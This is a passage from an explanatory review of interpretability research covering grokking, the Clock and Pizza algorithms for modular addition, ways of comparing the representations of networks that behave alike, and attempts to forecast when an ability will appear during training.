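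The plateau also depended on the network's design. Fairly wide networks whose units raised their input to the power *k* learned the same task, but their error fell steadily from the beginning, so sparse parity does not always produce a flat curve.

### Grokking

In the main parity experiments, the networks received new examples at every step, so they could not memorise them. When the set of examples was limited, networks sometimes memorised the answers first and found the general rule much later. Power, Burda and colleagues had earlier reported this delayed generalisation in small transformers and named it "grokking" (*Grokking*, 2022).

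One task was division modulo 97, which is arithmetic on numbers that wrap around after 96, like the hours on a clock. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol. The researchers trained it on half of all possible equations and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy on the training equations was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the unseen equations barely improved until step 100,000 and took almost a million steps to become nearly perfect.

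The amount of training data strongly affected this delay. On another task, with networks trained on 25% to 30% of the equations, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. At that rate, a network trained on 25% of the equations would take about five to eight times as long as one trained on 30%. Both would learn their training equations in a few thousand steps and then do badly on new ones for a long time. On one task with a more complicated formula, networks never generalised within the allotted training time, even with 95% of the equations. A memorising network's poor score on new examples therefore does not show whether it will generalise later.

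Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what happens inside such a network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which 100 + 20 gives 7. The training set held 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network went through it 40,000 times. It began to answer new pairs correctly after roughly 10,000 passes.

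### The trigonometric algorithm

The finished network adds numbers by turning them into angles. For a frequency *k*, it represents a number *a* by the cosine and sine of *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. A full turn brings an angle back to where it started, so adding angles automatically takes care of numbers that wrap around. The network then works as follows:

1. It looks up the cosines and sines for both inputs, *a* and *b*.
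2. It combines them into the cosine and sine of the total angle, using the identities

   cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

   sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

3. For every possible answer *c*, it computes

   cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) = cos *w*(*a* + *b*) cos *wc* + sin *w*(*a* + *b*) sin *wc*

   which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.
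4. It adds up these scores for several frequencies and chooses the answer with the highest total.

Using several frequencies widens the gap between the right answer's score and the best wrong answer's. With one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores about 2.6.

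The researchers checked this account by using a Fourier transform to break the network's output scores into waves of different frequencies, then removing some of them. Removing any of the five key frequencies made the network much worse. Keeping only those five reduced its loss by 70%, so the other waves had been slightly worsening the network's predictions, though the loss was already extremely low.

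### Progress before the test score changes

Knowing the algorithm allowed Nanda and colleagues to look for it at earlier checkpoints. They defined two measures. *Restricted loss* is the loss when the output keeps only the key frequencies (and a constant), so it shows how well the general algorithm works on its own. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs after removing the key frequencies, so it shows how well the network can answer those pairs without the general algorithm. Together with the ordinary losses, these measures divided training into three phases:

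| Phase | Passes through the data | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Formation of the general algorithm | 1,400–9,400 | Flat and low | Flat and high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Falls suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During the long middle phase, the network's answers barely changed, but it relied less and less on memorised pairs. It had largely built the general algorithm before its test accuracy jumped. The memorised solution presumably still interfered with the answers to new pairs until training removed it.

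Weight decay appears to drive the change, because the general algorithm can solve the task with smaller weights. The sum of the squared weights fell smoothly while the algorithm formed and more sharply during clean-up. With less weight decay, the networks took much longer to generalise, and without any regularisation they did not generalise. Power and colleagues saw delayed generalisation without weight decay, but they trained for up to a million steps and used small batches, whose random noise may have had an effect similar to that of weight decay. Two runs that differ only in weight decay could therefore both reach perfect training accuracy long before one of them generalises.

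*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how Varma and colleagues developed this into an account of two competing solutions, memorising the examples and learning a general algorithm. Memorising more examples requires larger weights, while the general algorithm needs weights of about the same size however many examples there are. With enough data, weight decay therefore favours the general algorithm. Varma and colleagues used this account to predict, correctly, that a network that had already generalised could go back to memorising after further training on a smaller dataset. A general solution can also disappear when the data change in the OLMo 3 experiments, although the mechanism there may be different.

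The two progress measures cannot be used to forecast a new ability, because calculating them requires five frequencies taken from the finished network. The researchers also measured how strongly the weights concentrated on a few frequencies, without specifying which ones. This measure needs less advance knowledge, but it rose sharply only during clean-up, when the test loss was already falling. The falling sum of squared weights gave an earlier sign, but weight decay could also shrink the weights of a network that never generalises. Nanda and colleagues say they had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

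### Two algorithms with the same accuracy

A network can reach perfect accuracy on modular addition in other ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one that always gave every position equal attention. Both learned to place the numbers around circles, but they used the circles differently.

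The network with ordinary attention used the trigonometric algorithm above, which the researchers call the Clock. The Clock requires multiplying values from the two inputs, which attention can do. The other network used a method they call the Pizza, which finds the point midway between the two numbers on the circle, then works out which slice that point falls in.

On a 12-hour clock, 11 + 2 and 12 + 1 both come to 1 o'clock, and both midpoints lie on the line from the centre towards half past twelve. The midpoint's angle is half the sum of the two numbers' angles, or the exact opposite of that direction. If *t* is half the total angle, the network can double it without multiplying the inputs because

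|cos *t*| − |sin *t*| ≈ cos 2*t*

and the network's units can easily compute absolute values. The two algorithms therefore give a possible answer *c* different scores:

Clock: cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

The extra factor in the Pizza's score shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle, and the method fails when they are exactly opposite. On a 12-hour clock, for example, the centre is the midpoint of both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8, although the two sums are different. The network avoids such errors by using several circles that order the numbers differently, so that pairs on opposite sides of one circle are closer together on another.

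Zhong and colleagues used three tests to tell the algorithms apart. The first compared how the output responds to small changes in the representation of each input. In the Pizza, changing either representation has the same effect, because the output depends only on their midpoint. The similarity between the two responses was 99.37% in the Pizza network and 33.36% in the Clock network.

The second test, called distance irrelevance, used only the score that the network gave to the right answer:

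distance irrelevance = (average standard deviation among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*) / (standard deviation among all pairs)

A low value means that the difference between the inputs largely determines how strongly the network favours the right answer. It was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock. This test does not require looking inside the network. The two networks' output scores differed in a way that could not be seen from accuracy, but the researchers had to know how to arrange those scores to see it.

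The third test removed some of the circles. With only its three main circles, the Clock network still got every answer right, while the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%. With just one, the Pizza network scored 32.8%, and its errors occurred at particular differences between the inputs. The intact networks were equally accurate, but removing circles affected them differently. The study did not train either network on a new task, so it does not show whether the choice of algorithm affects what a network can learn later.

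The researchers then varied the design between these two extremes by mixing ordinary attention with equal attention. The more ordinary attention a network had, the more likely it was to learn the Clock rather than the Pizza. Wider networks switched to the Clock only at higher levels of ordinary attention. Changing only the size of a network can therefore change its algorithm without changing its final accuracy, so a small network is an unreliable guide to how a larger one works.

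Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy on unseen pairs arranged the numbers in circles, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The researchers describe some of the other arrangements, such as lines and three-dimensional curves, but leave most of the algorithms behind them for later work. Even for addition modulo 59, the known algorithms therefore account for only a minority of the solutions in these experiments.

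### How much carries over to language models

The long delay between memorising and generalising is probably the hardest part to transfer to language models. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on the same set of about 3,800 pairs thousands of times, while language models train on most of their pre-training text only once or a few times. The delay depends on the set-up even in small networks. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced the delay on tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. According to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), researchers have observed grokking on only a limited number of classification tasks, though in other kinds of network as well as transformers.

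Networks can improve suddenly without repeated data. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough training pairs, the gap between training loss and test loss disappeared, but both still fell sharply after a delay. The parity networks also improved suddenly while receiving new examples at every step. This makes the plateau more relevant to language models than the memorisation that comes before it in grokking.

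A plateau may be harder to notice in a language model, because the model learns many skills at once and a skill that matters for few tokens barely changes the average loss. Many small drops at different times could add up to a smooth curve, unlike the flat curve of a parity network, even if the model learned each skill just as abruptly.

Recent studies examine whether large models show the same delayed generalisation. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) looks for ways to monitor the shift from memorisation to generalisation without a test set. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) analyses the role of model size by comparing the time needed to memorise with the time needed to generalise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes grokking in controlled settings as the most complete demonstration of progress measures.

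Another obstacle is that some of these methods rely on already knowing what the network will learn. Nanda and colleagues studied a task with one correct rule, reverse-engineered the solution with much manual work, and then looked for it at earlier checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues did something similar in Pythia by inserting attention patterns from a later checkpoint. An observer comparing two unfinished language models has no finished version of either, and the Clock and Pizza results suggest that a related finished model may use a different algorithm. Some measures, such as the movement of weights in the parity networks, need no finished model. But in a language model many skills change the weights at once, so an observer could not easily tell which ability the movement was leading to.

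## Comparing the insides of models that behave alike

Two networks with the same accuracy can use different algorithms, as the networks trained on modular addition did. An observer can ignore this difference until the models train further, take on a new task or have their weights disturbed. Their responses to those changes depend on their internal structure.

### Two weights and one behaviour

The smallest network with an internal layer multiplies its input by one weight and then by another:

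*y* = *w*<sub>2</sub>*w*<sub>1</sub>*x*

A network with *w*<sub>1</sub> = 2 and *w*<sub>2</sub> = 3 and one with *w*<sub>1</sub> = 6 and *w*<sub>2</sub> = 1 both compute 6*x*, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them.

Now train both networks towards a new target at *x* = 1, with half the squared error as the loss. The algorithm changes each weight in proportion to the error times the other weight, because the other weight determines how strongly the output responds. With learning rate *η*, one small step changes the product by about

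*η* × (target − *y*) × (*w*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + *w*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>)

The sum of squares is 13 for the first network and 37 for the second. If the target is 7 and the learning rate is 0.001, one step moves the first network's output from 6 to 6.013 and the second's to 6.037. The second network learns almost three times as fast, although the two behaved identically before the step.

This advantage persists because small training steps leave *w*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> − *w*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> almost unchanged. But it depends on training both networks at the same learning rate. With rates of 1/13 for the first network and 1/37 for the second, each gets within 0.04 of the target in a single step. A developer who tuned the rate separately for each network would barely notice the difference.

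Larger networks can also differ in what they are able to learn. Suppose two networks receive two unrelated numbers, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, and output *x*<sub>1</sub>. The first keeps both numbers in its hidden layer (the layer between input and output) but does not use *x*<sub>2</sub> at the output. The second keeps only *x*<sub>1</sub>. If a developer then retrains only the output layer to produce *x*<sub>2</sub>, the first network can learn the task perfectly, while the second can do no better than guess. Retraining the whole second network would solve the problem, but that would mean rebuilding its hidden layer.

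### How much freedom a hidden layer has

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived equations for every combination of weights with which a two-layer linear network can solve a task with the lowest possible error. The second layer can undo any reversible change to the first, so the network's output stays the same. The hidden layer can also carry information that the task does not need, provided the output layer ignores it or cancels it out. In a task about the positions of items in a hierarchy, they found a perfect solution in which the hidden representations of the items formed the shape of an elephant.

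Two networks with identical hidden layers can also compute different functions, because their output weights may differ. When Braun and colleagues tried in simulations to predict one network's hidden activity from another's, their success depended mainly on which type of solution each network had, and much less on whether the two computed the same function.

They then found that requiring a network to be robust to noise in its weights forces it to use a representation that reflects its task. Requiring robustness to noise in the input does not, and neither does requiring good performance on new data, since a network with the lowest possible error on a second dataset can still have an almost arbitrary hidden layer.

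The two-weight networks show why. Random noise in the input, with variance *σ*<sup>2</sup>, passes through both weights, so the average squared error it causes is 36*σ*<sup>2</sup> for either network. Noise in the weights has a different effect. If each weight receives independent noise and *x* = 1, the average squared error is

*σ*<sup>2</sup>(*w*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + *w*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>) + *σ*<sup>4</sup>

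With *σ* = 0.1, this is 0.13 for the first network and 0.37 for the second. Among all pairs of weights whose product is 6, the sum of squares is smallest when both equal √6, or both equal −√6. Input noise therefore affects all the pairs equally, while weight noise favours the balanced ones. (The same sum measures how sharp a solution is, so here the flatter network learns more slowly at a given rate.)

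In larger linear networks, the damage from input noise depends only on the overall input-output mapping, while the damage from weight noise depends on the size of the hidden activity plus the size of the output weights. Weight noise therefore does more damage when a network carries unnecessary information, which increases the hidden activity, or amplifies a signal in one layer only to shrink it in the next. The networks that minimise this damage all represent inputs with the same pattern of similarities, so their hidden representations can differ only by a rotation or a reflection.

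Ordinary training may impose a similar restriction without deliberately added noise. Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, which in the small example is also lowest for the balanced pairs. Braun and colleagues suggest that methods favouring small weights could help explain why separately trained networks often have similar representations. However, their equations describe which solutions exist and don't predict which ones training will find.

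They also tested nonlinear networks with 1,024 hidden units, trained to recognise handwritten digits. They adjusted the weights of one network so that its hidden activity on 1,024 training images resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing its answer to any training image. They then altered networks in ways that left every output exactly the same, for example by adding hidden units whose outgoing weights were zero. Noise in the weights connected these units to the output, and the altered networks then got worse faster than the originals.

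### Comparing representations by their geometry

Because the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, researchers do not compare two models unit by unit. They give both models the same inputs and compare how each model arranges them. A common measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, it starts with a table of the similarities between the representations of every pair of inputs, after subtracting the average representation. If the tables have entries *K*<sub>*ij*</sub> and *L*<sub>*ij*</sub>, then

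CKA = Σ *K*<sub>*ij*</sub>*L*<sub>*ij*</sub> / √(Σ *K*<sub>*ij*</sub><sup>2</sup> × Σ *L*<sub>*ij*</sub><sup>2</sup>)

The score is 1 when the tables are proportional. Rotating a representation or enlarging it evenly does not change the score.

CKA is exactly 1 for the two-weight networks because their hidden values, 2*x* and 6*x*, differ only by a constant factor. CKA therefore does not detect the difference that made one network learn almost three times as fast as the other.

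*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA can also give high scores to unrelated models. When representations have many dimensions relative to the number of inputs, some of their patterns will match by chance, so wider models score higher. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score.

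To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model so that they no longer correspond to those of the other, then repeat the whole comparison many times. If *τ* is the score that shuffled data exceed only 5% of the time, a real score *s* becomes

calibrated score = (*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*)

or zero if *s* is below *τ*. With invented numbers, a pair of small models might score 0.30 with a threshold of 0.05, and a pair of large ones 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25. The raw scores suggest that the large models are more alike, but the calibrated scores are 0.26 for the small pair and 0.20 for the large pair.

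Two models can have a high CKA score and still differ in ways that affect their output. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which representations vary most, but a choice between two likely words may depend on a small difference. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) gives the example "She poured the milk into the", which could continue with "cup" or "glass". A language model gives each token a score called a logit, then converts the logits to probabilities. If "cup" and "glass" are equally likely and share all the probability, raising one logit by 1 and lowering the other by 1 changes the split from 50–50 to 88–12. The same change to the logits of two very unlikely tokens has almost no effect on the probabilities.

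Xu changed the final internal state of ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families along the 5% of directions that the output layer amplifies least. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of the same length but altered the predicted probabilities several times as much on average. Much of the average effect came from a minority of texts. Depending on the model, the changes had more effect than random ones on only 47% to 68% of documents. The experiment covered only this final state and did not test how often CKA misses such differences in practice.

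### Joining the layers of two models

Stitching is a more direct test of whether one model can use another's representations. Researchers connect the early layers of one trained model to the later layers of another through a small new layer, and train only that new layer. If the combined model performs as well as the model that supplied the later layers, the early layers provide the information those later layers require.

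Stitching can succeed in one direction and fail in the other, because a representation that keeps more information can supply one that keeps less. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) therefore recommend stitching both ways in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. In 12,459 comparisons between layers across 58 image-recognition models, they found that success often differed with the direction.

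Stitching can also make models look alike when they rely on different cues. In a set of pictures where every red object is round, one model could sort the objects by colour and another by shape. A connecting layer could learn to translate "red" into "round", and the combined model would work until it was given a red cube. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) describes an experiment by another group in which image models trained to use different cues appeared compatible in this way.

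Their remedy is to train the connecting layer on artificial inputs, using the second model's response to those inputs as a guide. For each training picture, they adjust random noise until the first model represents it almost exactly as it represents the picture. The resulting input can still differ from the picture in ways the first model ignores. If the second model also represents the two similarly, the connecting layer can still learn a useful translation. If it responds to something the first model ignores, the translation will be poor and the combined model will do badly on ordinary pictures. Athanasiadis and colleagues report that this method reveals differences that ordinary stitching misses.

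### What agreement on one task guarantees

Almudévar and Ortega call two representations functionally similar for a task if both contain the same information about its answers. They also prove that such representations are functionally similar for any coarser task, meaning one whose answers follow from the answers to the original. For example, if two representations contain the same information for distinguishing oaks, maples and various fish, they also contain the same information for distinguishing trees from fish. The reverse does not hold, since both could identify trees while only one contains the information needed to tell an oak from a maple.

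The researchers tested this on an image dataset whose 100 classes are arranged in 20 broader groups. They used stitching to measure how interchangeable the same networks were on each version of the task. The networks were almost always at least as interchangeable on the 20 groups as on the 100 classes. The researchers attributed the rare exceptions to noise in training the connecting layers.

Reconstructing the input is the most detailed task. Two representations that are equivalent for this task are equivalent for every task whose answers depend only on the input. In the experiments, layers with nearly identical representations almost always worked well in each other's place. Many layers with quite different representations did too, because a task usually needs only part of what a network represents.

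Applied to language models, the result suggests that early agreement guarantees little. If two models agree only because both have learned word frequencies, they will also agree on other tasks that need only word frequencies. The theorem does not determine whether they will agree on copying a string of numbers or adding two numbers, though shared training data may well keep them alike on those tasks.

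The guarantee also requires exact equivalence, whereas real models are only approximately alike. Whether two representations count as equivalent depends on which transformations the connecting layer can apply. They may look different if it can only rotate them but match closely if it can apply any linear transformation. Almudévar and Ortega tested only image networks and stitched only networks of the same broad type.

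### Do capable models become more alike?

Hidden differences would be less of a concern if models grew more alike as they improved. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that models' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the models grow more capable, even if some learned from images and others from text. Their evidence included the finding that more capable language models had representations more similar to those of vision models.

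Gröger and colleagues repeated this comparison with their correction for chance, using 1,024 matched images and texts and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA scores and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the researchers no longer saw the scores rise systematically with model size. A different measure, the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common, still correlated with capability at about 0.85. The researchers conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are close together but not on the distances between them.

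*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. The researchers therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they found the shortest set of links that connects all the items, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that the two models' trees shared. This agreement also generally rose with capability. Like local agreement, it weakened when the researchers required the lengths of the shared links to match more closely. On this evidence, convergence extends beyond close neighbours, but it concerns which items are related more than how far apart they are.

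Language models can still differ considerably in which texts they place close together. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared how models arrange passages of web text. Agreement between pairs of models was about 0.53 over all the passages but only about 0.10 within the smallest neighbourhoods. Two models could both place recipes far from contracts, for instance, but differ in which recipes they place closest together. This is compatible with the findings of Gröger and colleagues, who measured whether agreement rises with capability, not whether it is higher among close neighbours than overall.

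*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) links some of the structure that models share to the statistics of language. If those statistics are the main cause, models trained on similar text could share this structure even if their other abilities differ. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) challenges the inference that similar representations reflect a single underlying reality. Forecasters do not need that inference, but they need to know whether two particular models will converge, and a trend across finished models is not enough to tell them.

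Studies of circuits, the sets of attention heads and other components that a model uses for a task, bear more directly on abilities. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges and colleagues traced circuits for simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The components that supported each task appeared after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. Later in training, different heads sometimes took over a role, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. This suggests that an algorithm found in a small model will often be present in a larger one, though only for tasks that the small model can already do. It is not a general rule, since the modular addition networks could change algorithm as they widened.

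### The same picture from differently organised networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar and colleagues argue that networks with the same output can differ internally. They studied small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull, by computing the colour at every position. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly chose images they liked and the program randomly changed the networks that had drawn them. The researchers then used ordinary gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same pictures.

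The outputs were almost identical, but the networks responded differently to changes in their weights. In the Picbreeder skull network, changing one weight could open the mouth or close an eye while leaving the rest of the face intact. In the trained network, such changes mostly distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation, because it handles related parts of the picture separately and mixes parts that should be independent. They suggest that the same problem in large models could limit creativity, generalisation and later learning.

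The experiment shows that networks with nearly identical outputs can be organised differently in important ways, but its relevance to language models is much less certain. A network can draw one fixed skull without representing the mouth as a movable part. Training on many skulls, some with open mouths, would be more likely to produce that representation. The Picbreeder networks also descended from networks that drew a series of other pictures, whereas each trained network had only one target. Language models learn from far more varied data, which might favour the better organisation without any change to the training method.

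The split in the weights of the hundred fine-tuned BERT models is some evidence that language models that differ internally can also differ in how they behave on unfamiliar inputs. To test Kumar and colleagues' suggestion, researchers would need to take equally capable language models that differ in how fractured their representations are and give each the same further training.

### How internal structure settles at different sizes

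Examining a model's insides early in training is most useful if its internal structure has already begun to settle. In *Tending Towards Stability*, Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) measured this settling in five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used CKA to compare each layer's activity at successive checkpoints with its activity at the end of training, separately for the attention part and the feed-forward part, which processes each token's information on its own.

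After 20% of training, the largest model's average similarity to its final state was 0.7 for attention and 0.8 for the feed-forward parts. In the two smallest models, it was about 0.5 for both. Early layers settled before later ones at every size. The larger models settled sooner on average because more of their later layers settled early in training, while many layers in the small models kept changing until near the end.

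An early checkpoint may therefore be a better guide to the final model's structure in a large model than in a small one. But a similarity of 0.8 still allows changes that affect behaviour, especially as CKA can miss small but important differences. OLMo 3 32B, a much larger model, lost and regained its ability to answer some sums late in training. The researchers also didn't correct the scores for chance, so width could have inflated them, though only very slightly if they used all of the roughly two million tokens in the batch they tested.

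Diehl Martinez and colleagues found that layers that settled early tended to have a higher effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a layer's weights meaningfully use. A layer that spreads its strength evenly over 100 dimensions has an effective rank of 100, and one that relies almost entirely on two has an effective rank close to 2. The association was strong for the attention parts at every model size but mostly weak for the feed-forward parts. The researchers report a correlation and do not claim that low rank causes slow settling.

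Earlier researchers had linked low rank in the output layer to the tendency of small models to get worse late in training. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, a 2026 study of 108 models similar to OLMo, found that low effective rank in that layer accompanies this decline but does not cause it. Some low-rank models did not decline. Two small models with equally low rank could therefore perform differently later in training.

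Large and small models can also develop in the same order, even if their individual layers settle at different times. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that the geometry of representations went through the same three phases, in the same order, in OLMo models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and Pythia models of 160 million to 12 billion.

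Xu, who also studied the choice between "cup" and "glass", made a stronger claim about size in an earlier paper, *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*. Xu tested whether the distances between a layer's representations reflect the directions that the output layer uses for prediction more than they reflect random directions. They did in all ten models tested, which were seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and three models from other families. In the late layers of small models, this alignment weakened during training even as the loss continued to improve, while large models kept it throughout. The small models represented each token with at most 1,024 numbers, and the large ones with at least 2,048.

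According to Xu, a few dominant directions in the small models drift away from those the output layer uses. These dominant directions mask the useful structure without destroying it, and removing them restores the alignment. A measure based on distances could therefore make a small model appear to have lost information that it still has. The evidence that size is responsible is limited, because the Pythia models differ in depth and, in some cases, learning rate as well as width. Xu has since replaced the preprint with the paper on the smallest singular directions, whose main text does not repeat the claim about scale.

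## Forecasting an ability before it appears

Researchers found most of the internal signs described so far by looking back at models that had already gained the ability. A forecaster has to make a prediction before the outcome is known. Several recent studies try to predict, during a training run or even before it, whether and when a model will gain an ability. Few of them measure how often their warnings would be wrong.

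### Lead time and false alarms

Suppose that researchers track a signal during training and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. They also fix a criterion for the arrival of the ability, such as a certain score on two tests in a row. Then

lead time = step at which the ability arrives − step of the alarm

The false-alarm rate is the share of runs in which the ability never appears that raise an alarm anyway. It is easy to improve either the lead time or the false-alarm rate by making the other worse. Raising an alarm at step 1 of every run gives the longest possible lead time and misses nothing, but the false-alarm rate is 100%. Raising an alarm only once the ability has appeared avoids all false alarms but gives no warning.

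When an ability is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make a large share of alarms false. If 10% of runs gain the ability, and an alarm flags 90% of those runs and 5% of the others, a third of all alarms will be false.

These definitions largely follow *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a preprint that also recommends measuring false alarms on models trained so that they cannot gain the ability, either because learning it would not help them fit their data or because their architecture cannot support it. Runs that ended too soon are a poor choice, since the alarm may have been right.

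Work on grokking shows how difficult it is to do without such runs. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Yongzhong Xu (2026) measured how much the order of two training steps matters. Training a network on batch A and then batch B usually produces slightly different weights than training it on B first, and the difference depends on the curvature of the loss. On a task of turning commands such as "jump twice" into actions, 12 of 13 runs generalised, and the measure rose sharply beforehand in 11 of those 12. On a task of tracking the depth of nested brackets, 15 of 16 runs generalised, and the measure rose sharply beforehand in all 15. In the slowest runs, the rise came within the first tenth of the time to generalisation.

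Each set therefore contained only one run that did not generalise, which is far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. A very early warning also does not show when the network will generalise. Xu fitted a formula for the command task, lead = 0.149 × *t*<sup>1.18</sup>, where *t* is the step at which the network generalises and lead is the number of steps between the alarm and *t*. When *t* is above about 39,000, the formula puts the alarm before the start of training, and the slowest run took about 115,000 steps. The signal does seem to be connected to the cause of generalisation, since disturbances that strengthened the signal sped up generalisation by about 32% on the command task and 50% on the bracket task.

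*Less is More* (2025) reports another sign of grokking, a fall in the number of dimensions that the training examples' representations locally occupy. The number stayed flat in the two runs that did not generalise, but this is again a very small sample.

Howe's own experiments on grokking, with 466 runs, give reasons for caution. One signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning but raised false alarms on new runs, because it had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training rather than the approach of generalisation. The size of the weights was a useful signal in ordinary runs, but its median lead time fell to zero when Howe held that size fixed.

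### Thirty runs that differ only in their seed

For the main experiment, Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on the same artificial language with the same settings. Some stretches of the text repeated at varying distances, so a model could improve by copying. Howe counted a model as able to copy once repetition lowered its loss by at least 2 nats on two tests in a row. A drop of 2 nats makes the right token about 7.4 times as probable.

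Copying requires a previous-token head as well as a copying head. Howe raised the alarm when a head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10 for attention to the preceding token, and compared this with two other signals:

| Signal | Rank correlation with the arrival of copying | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
| A previous-token head forms | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| The training loss falls below a threshold | 0.977 | 50 steps |
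| Copying begins to improve gradually | −0.03 | – |

The loss ranks the runs just as well, but only because it falls as the model starts to copy. Howe had planned to compare the signals by correlation alone, but concluded from this result that a forecast needs both numbers. The loss threshold was the best one in hindsight, which favours the loss. A fairer comparison would measure how well the loss ranks the runs 975 steps ahead.

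The early change in behaviour did not help rank the runs. But with 30 runs, a correlation near zero is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.35 in either direction, so behaviour may still carry a little information about timing.

The correlation for the head is high because the seeds differed mainly in how long they took to form the first head. Copying arrived between steps 5,650 and 7,400, but always 825 to 1,125 steps after the head formed. The method cannot forecast copying until the head forms, which happened about 84% of the way to copying. At step 4,000, for example, it cannot predict which of two runs without the head will copy first.

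The arrival times differed by a factor of only 1.31, just above the minimum of 1.3 Howe had set in advance. Someone who knew the recipe and always guessed the middle of the range would be wrong by at most 875 steps. The head narrowed the range to an interval 300 steps wide, which contained the actual arrival time for all 15 seeds Howe had set aside for checking.

### A language built to break the rule

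Howe also trained 15 models that could not learn to copy. Ten were trained on text without repetition, and five had only one layer. None triggered an alarm. But in this language the next token depends only on the current one, so attending to the preceding token improves a model's predictions only when the text repeats. Training without repetition therefore did not favour forming the head, though Howe had expected it to form anyway.

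The next experiment used a language in which the preceding token also affects what comes next, so the head is useful whether or not the model can copy. Howe trained ten models that could not learn to copy, and all ten produced a false alarm between steps 650 and 4,400. Using the gradual change in behaviour alone also gave brief false alarms in two of ten runs.

Requiring both signals at the same test solved the problem. This joint alarm never went off in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs that did learn to copy, the alarms came in exactly the same order as the ability, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. If the head formed as early in these runs as in the blocked ones, the timing of the joint alarm must have depended mainly on the behaviour. Behaviour would then have predicted the timing well in the second language, although it was useless in the first, and ten runs are too few to explain the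 difference.

Ordinary text is more like the second language, because the preceding word nearly always helps to predict the next one. A previous-token head alone is therefore probably a poor warning sign in a real language model. Across all the experiments, the joint alarm was never falsely triggered in 33 blocked runs. Howe calls this certified, but the result is still compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

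The rule for the first language, with its fixed gap of about 975 steps, also worked on new models. Howe froze it, then tested it on a wider network with less repetition and on a language with different word statistics. The predicted intervals contained the right answer in 10 of 10 and 9 of 10 runs. Halving the learning rate or the batch size, however, made the gap about 2.3 times as long. What stayed roughly constant was the fraction of the way to copying at which the alarm came, which ranged from 0.74 to 0.90 over 80 runs. Howe therefore replaced the fixed gap with a range:

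arrival of copying = 1.11 to 1.36 × step of the alarm

This succeeded in all five runs at another learning rate, but the interval is much wider. An alarm at step 5,500 gives an interval from about step 6,100 to step 7,500, which is only slightly narrower than the range containing all 30 original runs.

This is a single-author preprint about one ability in two-layer models trained on artificial languages. Howe recorded the predictions in advance and reports many that failed, which makes the successes more credible, but the record is in Howe's own repository, not with a third party. Howe ran everything on a single consumer graphics card, so other researchers could repeat the experiment without expensive hardware.

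### Public checkpoints and the missing seeds

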